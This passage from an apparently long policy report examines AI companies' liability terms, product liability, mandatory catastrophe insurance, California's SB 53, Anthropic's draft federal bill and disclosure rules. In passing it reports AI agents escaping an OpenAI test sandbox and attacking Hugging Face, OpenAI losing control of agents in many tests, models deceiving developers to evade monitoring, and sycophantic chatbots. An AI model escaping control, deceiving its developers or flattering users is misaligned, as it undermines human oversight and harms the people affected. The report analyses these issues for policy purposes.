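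| If outsiders sue over a customer's use | No indemnity from individuals | The customer covers Anthropic's costs | Each side covers some claims | Each side covers some claims |

The business columns come from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's January 2026 version keeps the 12-month limit and arbitration.

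Both companies will defend a business customer against claims that their AI copied someone's work, without the usual limit on liability. They offer no such protection against claims over the AI's bad advice. If a travel agency builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and it misleads travellers, the agency can recover at most a year's fees from OpenAI, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent. The agency must also cover OpenAI's costs if the travellers sue OpenAI over the chatbot. As in Tsoy's model, the agency's losses would affect OpenAI mainly through the fee it can charge.

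Customers cannot easily avoid such terms by switching companies. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat offered to customers in the European Union (EU). All six companies refused to guarantee accuracy or performance, even to paying customers, and could change the service without notice. Pandit and colleagues think many of these terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, but no court has ruled on their analysis.

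Competition has therefore not led these companies to offer better guarantees, at least to consumers. But the terms are poor evidence of investor pressure, since software companies used similar ones long before the AI boom, and Google and Microsoft use them too despite earning large profits.

OpenAI's terms also forbid class actions, in which many customers sue together. If a fault costs a million subscribers $20 each, the total loss is $20 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $20. Customers' lawyers get around such bans by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees. If the company paid $2,000 in fees per claim, 10,000 claims would cost it $20 million before anyone decided who was right. OpenAI's terms group similar claims in batches of up to 50 with one set of fees per batch, so the same claims would cost $400,000.

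Anthropic's terms for individual customers have no arbitration clause, so those customers can try to sue as a group. Karl Kahn, a subscriber, has filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic's Max plans provided less usage than the company advertised.

The law does not always enforce these limits. California does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm. The limits also do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi. Most importantly, US courts generally do not let the seller of a defective product use its terms to avoid paying a consumer injured by the product. Whether this rule covers chatbots depends on whether they legally count as products.

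### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. In most US states, an injured person can claim that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

To prove a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would have prevented ten injuries, each causing $1 million in losses. A company that left it out would have a weak defence, because the losses prevented would have been twice the safeguard's cost. The injured person's task is easier in California, where the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury.

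AI companies' frequent updates can help plaintiffs prove that a product was defectively designed. Someone harmed by the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 could argue that a safer design was available, because OpenAI restored the previous version within days. It is harder to prove that a chatbot's replies caused a particular injury, as in the lawsuits over users' suicides.

A company can protect itself against failure-to-warn claims by adding a warning, which is cheaper than changing the product. OpenAI and Anthropic already tell users that answers may be wrong, but a general warning may not be enough if the company knows of a specific danger, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations. A warning also usually does not excuse a design that the company could easily have made safer.

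Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Traditional product law covers physical objects, while people who provide services or information usually owe damages only if they were careless. In 1991, a federal appeals court considered the case of two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The court refused to treat the book's information as a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too.

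A chatbot resembles both the book and the charts. The judge in the first Character.AI death case therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to sycophancy, which results from how a company trained the model but appears only in what the model writes. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the question by making AI systems products under federal law.

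The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI that customers use over the internet, if a company puts it on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this too difficult to prove and the claim is probably right.

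The directive also covers faults that a company adds in an update or fails to correct while it still controls the product. Companies cannot use their terms to limit what they owe, so the $100 caps will not apply to these claims.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. If an agent deleted the wedding pictures, the couple could claim for their own copies, but the photographer could not claim for copies used for work. Someone who only lost money by following a chatbot's bad advice could not claim either.

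Product liability gives a company a reason to prevent injuries that victims can trace to it. It gives the company less reason to prevent thousands of small losses, and much less to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

### When a company cannot pay

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. Extra precautions costing $200 million a year would halve that risk, saving society an average of $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion), well over their cost. But shareholders can lose no more than the $10 billion the company is worth, so the precautions would save them an average of only $50 million a year. Because that is less than the precautions cost, the company does better financially without them.

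Higher damages do not help, because the company could not pay them. Only a company worth more than $40 billion would have a financial reason to take the precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth far more than that, but they do not hold all that value in cash, and a company that caused a disaster might lose most of its value before the victims reached court. A government might also rescue a company it considered too important to fail, which would further weaken the incentive to take precautions.

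A law could give an AI company a financial reason to prevent a disaster by requiring it to insure against one. Suppose the company must carry $50 billion of cover, and precautions costing $200 million a year would halve the annual risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Leaving out the insurer's own costs and profit, the fair premium would fall from $500 million a year to $250 million. If the insurer can check the precautions and adjusts its price, the company would save a net $50 million a year by taking them.

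If an insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, it charges them the same price, so its pricing gives them no reason to spend more on safety. Insurance can even make a company less careful if the company expects someone else to pay for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard.

### When insurance makes companies safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the paper.

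Insurers can make customers more careful by charging risky customers more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, inspecting them, refusing cover unless they follow rules, and rejecting claims from those who broke the rules. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But insurers have also set prices too low in order to win business from each other, failed to agree on common standards, and rewarded customers for completing checklists or concealing information that might help someone sue them.

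Trout expects insurance to do the least good for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own buyers, since companies already lose customers and face ordinary lawsuits over these. Insurance can do more about rare disasters that harm outsiders, because few customers will switch companies over such a risk, the company may be unable to pay for the damage, and confident founders tend to underestimate the danger. By this reasoning, insurance would help more with an escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face than with a sycophantic chatbot.

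Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to develop by itself, and proposes a narrow legal requirement that a few leading AI developers insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would do this through a mutual, a specialised insurer that they own together. The law would forbid a developer from using a captive, an insurer that it owns alone, because victims could then still be paid only from the developer's own money.

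In a mutual insurer, each company helps pay for its competitors' disasters, so it has a reason to want them to be careful. The owners of US nuclear plants already have a similar arrangement. Each must buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers. A single insurer also avoids the price competition that has led other insurers to neglect risk.

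The proposal requires the insurer to estimate risks that have no track record. Nobody knows whether the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and the fair price differs a thousandfold between the two. Inspections could still show which developers are more careful. But the developers would own the insurer, and if they all wanted to move faster, it might relax its standards. It could also become an obstacle for new companies that need its cover to compete. Mandatory insurance would therefore probably work better alongside a regulator with access to the same evidence than as a substitute for one.

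### California's safety law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and report publicly on each new frontier model when they release it. The law also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

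SB 53 lets each company write its own framework rather than setting a safety standard. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore legally withdraw its promise to pause. A company can also reduce its risk of breaking the law by promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

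The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to stop a dangerous test, continuing saves it $1.5 million on average, so even a guaranteed penalty of $1 million would not make it stop the test.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to KQED, the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported because it did not injure anyone or cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

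The law covers one kind of incident even if nobody is harmed, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls in a way that reveals a much greater risk of catastrophe. But it excludes deception during tests "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state might dispute that because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. It would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just going unnoticed.

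A duty to report would have made little difference to this attack, because OpenAI announced its role one day after finding the evidence. It would have mattered more for incidents that OpenAI did not disclose, including most of the 80 or more times it lost control of agents during tests. Reports under SB 53 go to the state, which plans to publish only anonymous totals. California's data breach law, by contrast, requires a company that loses people's personal data to tell those people.

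Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that he wrote a bill the governor would sign. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill in 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". SB 53 has the same limitation, and a company that learns to train powerful models with less computing power could fall outside it, but the law requires a state agency to review its definitions every year.

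### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 may do more good through its protections for employees than through incident reports, because employees often learn of a danger first. Under the law, staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to their managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. Companies may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

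Legal protection for whistleblowers changes a company's incentives by making problems harder to keep secret. It also prevents companies from using contracts to silence protected staff, as OpenAI's old exit agreements might have done.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring might qualify if managing such risks was part of their jobs. An engineer on another team would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and many dangerous decisions at AI companies are legal. SB 53 also does not protect someone who talks to a reporter, even though the public learned about the OpenAI warnings that way.

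### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress. On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a rival draft that Anthropic had been privately showing to lawmakers.

CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A federal judge would decide, according to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

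These numbers also appear in SB 53, but for a different purpose:

| | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds determine | Which risks companies must plan for and which disasters they must report | When the government can block a model |
| Outside evaluation | Companies describe any they use | Regular evaluations by registered evaluators |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days after a company discovers an incident | 72 hours after evaluators complete an assessment that finds an imminent risk |
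| Power to stop a release | None | A federal judge |
| Other laws | Overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk | Overrides some state laws on disclosure and incident reports |

The attack on Hugging Face would not have met the draft's standard by itself. The agents escaped and carried out a cyberattack, but the damage was far below $1 billion, so the government would have had to persuade a judge that something much worse was about to happen. Harm from a chatbot that encourages suicide would not qualify, however many people it affected, because the draft does not list that kind of harm.

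Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The bill gives the government a new power, but companies could argue that its high federal standard rules out action on weaker evidence. The bill could also replace parts of SB 53 and make Congress less willing to pass anything stricter.

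The evaluators in Anthropic's draft AI safety bill might not be very independent. They would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition rules out paying for a favourable result, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract would still have a reason to avoid a harsh report, unless someone other than the company chose the evaluator. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest.

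Anthropic told *Politico* that its leaked draft of an AI safety bill reflected sensible policies it had promoted openly since June. After safety advocates objected, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would still create duties, including for Anthropic, that no federal law now imposes.

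Anthropic circulated the bill in the months before its IPO, when making it hard for the government to block models would have reassured investors. There is no public evidence that investors asked for the bill, and a company without shareholders would also prefer that the government could rarely block its products. The draft is stronger evidence that a company known for its concern about safety still has commercial interests in how Congress regulates it.

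### The case for standard disclosures

Customers and insurers cannot reward a safer product unless they can recognise one. The AI Disclosures Project, led by Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss, wants AI companies to report on their products in a standard form, much as publicly traded companies report their finances. It argues that common accounting rules helped stock markets grow by letting investors trust and compare companies' figures.

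OpenAI has chosen to publish the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning. If every chatbot company had to publish that figure every quarter and calculate it the same way, parents and regulators could see which products were improving. Without a common definition, a company can look safer than its rivals by counting fewer conversations as showing those signs.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or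 financial advice.

This fits the claim that companies avoid research that could embarrass them or help someone sue. But the figure for universities was only 6%, and commercial pressure is less likely to explain that. Academics may neglect these subjects because companies hold the records of how people use AI, and perhaps also because other topics are more fashionable. The study relied on an AI model and keyword searches to classify the papers, and it could not count research that companies didn't publish.

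Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers structured access to records from products in use. They accept that this could expose companies to lawsuits, and suggest protecting companies from some claims in return. That would help researchers find faults, but it could leave the people those faults harmed with less compensation. A reasonable compromise would protect a company from claims over sharing its records, while leaving it liable for any harm the records reveal. Users' private conversations would also need protection.

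The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of disclosures about AI models. According to ConductAtlas, companies could comply by publishing system cards, the reports that many already release with new models. This would cost companies little, but system cards mostly describe tests done before release, which company researchers already cover best.

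Disclosure rules don't stop a company from lying. But because Kubient had to publish its IPO documents, prosecutors could base their case on a specific false statement about its AI.

### Objections to stricter rules

In *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, Harrison (2025) argues that large AI companies support safety rules because the rules keep out competitors. Harrison points out that companies' positions tend to match their business interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invested in closed models that run in their data centres, while Meta, which then gave its models away, favoured openness. Vice President JD Vance similarly warned governments in Paris in February 2025 to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for regulation. Harrison invests in startups at the firm Contrary, so the argument also fits Harrison's own business interests.

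The concern is reasonable because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If lawyers, tests and reports cost $5 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic earns that much in about 40 minutes. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by placing its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Product liability has no such exemption, and a small company can face a large claim. But exempting small companies from liability would leave the people they injure without compensation.

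A rule that serves large companies' interests may be good or bad, so it is more useful to ask whom it covers and what it requires than who supports it. A dominant company may ask for weak rules as well as strict ones. For example, Anthropic's draft would override state laws that its critics want to keep.

Rules can also delay products that help people. If Waymo's robotaxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, as the evidence so far suggests, then every month of unnecessary delay causes injuries. Liability can also lead companies to withdraw useful products. Suppose that each year a free chatbot that answers medical questions is worth $100 million to its users, earns its maker $10 million and causes $20 million of harm. Society is better off with the chatbot, but if the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $10 million a year and might close the service.

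The company would have other options, such as charging a little or preventing the most common errors, and liability is meant to encourage companies to prevent errors. The size of the problem also depends on the rule. SB 53 does not require companies to get permission to release a model, and Anthropic's draft would block a release only in an extreme case. A serious accident can cause a longer delay than either rule, as Cruise's did.

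Companies may also comply without becoming safer. They can write vague frameworks, hire lenient evaluators, and complete an insurer's checklist while ignoring dangers that are not on it. Detailed rules make such evasion harder, but they go out of date quickly because models change every few months.

Insurers and courts can partly make up for the weakness of rules that check paperwork, because they also judge results. A company that has completed every form still owes damages if its product was defective, and a mutual insurer's members still have to pay for a disaster at a company that passed its inspection. But courts act only after someone has been harmed, and insurers learn most from past accidents. To prevent the first disaster of a new kind, regulators need people inside the company who will report the danger, and the authority to act on those reports.
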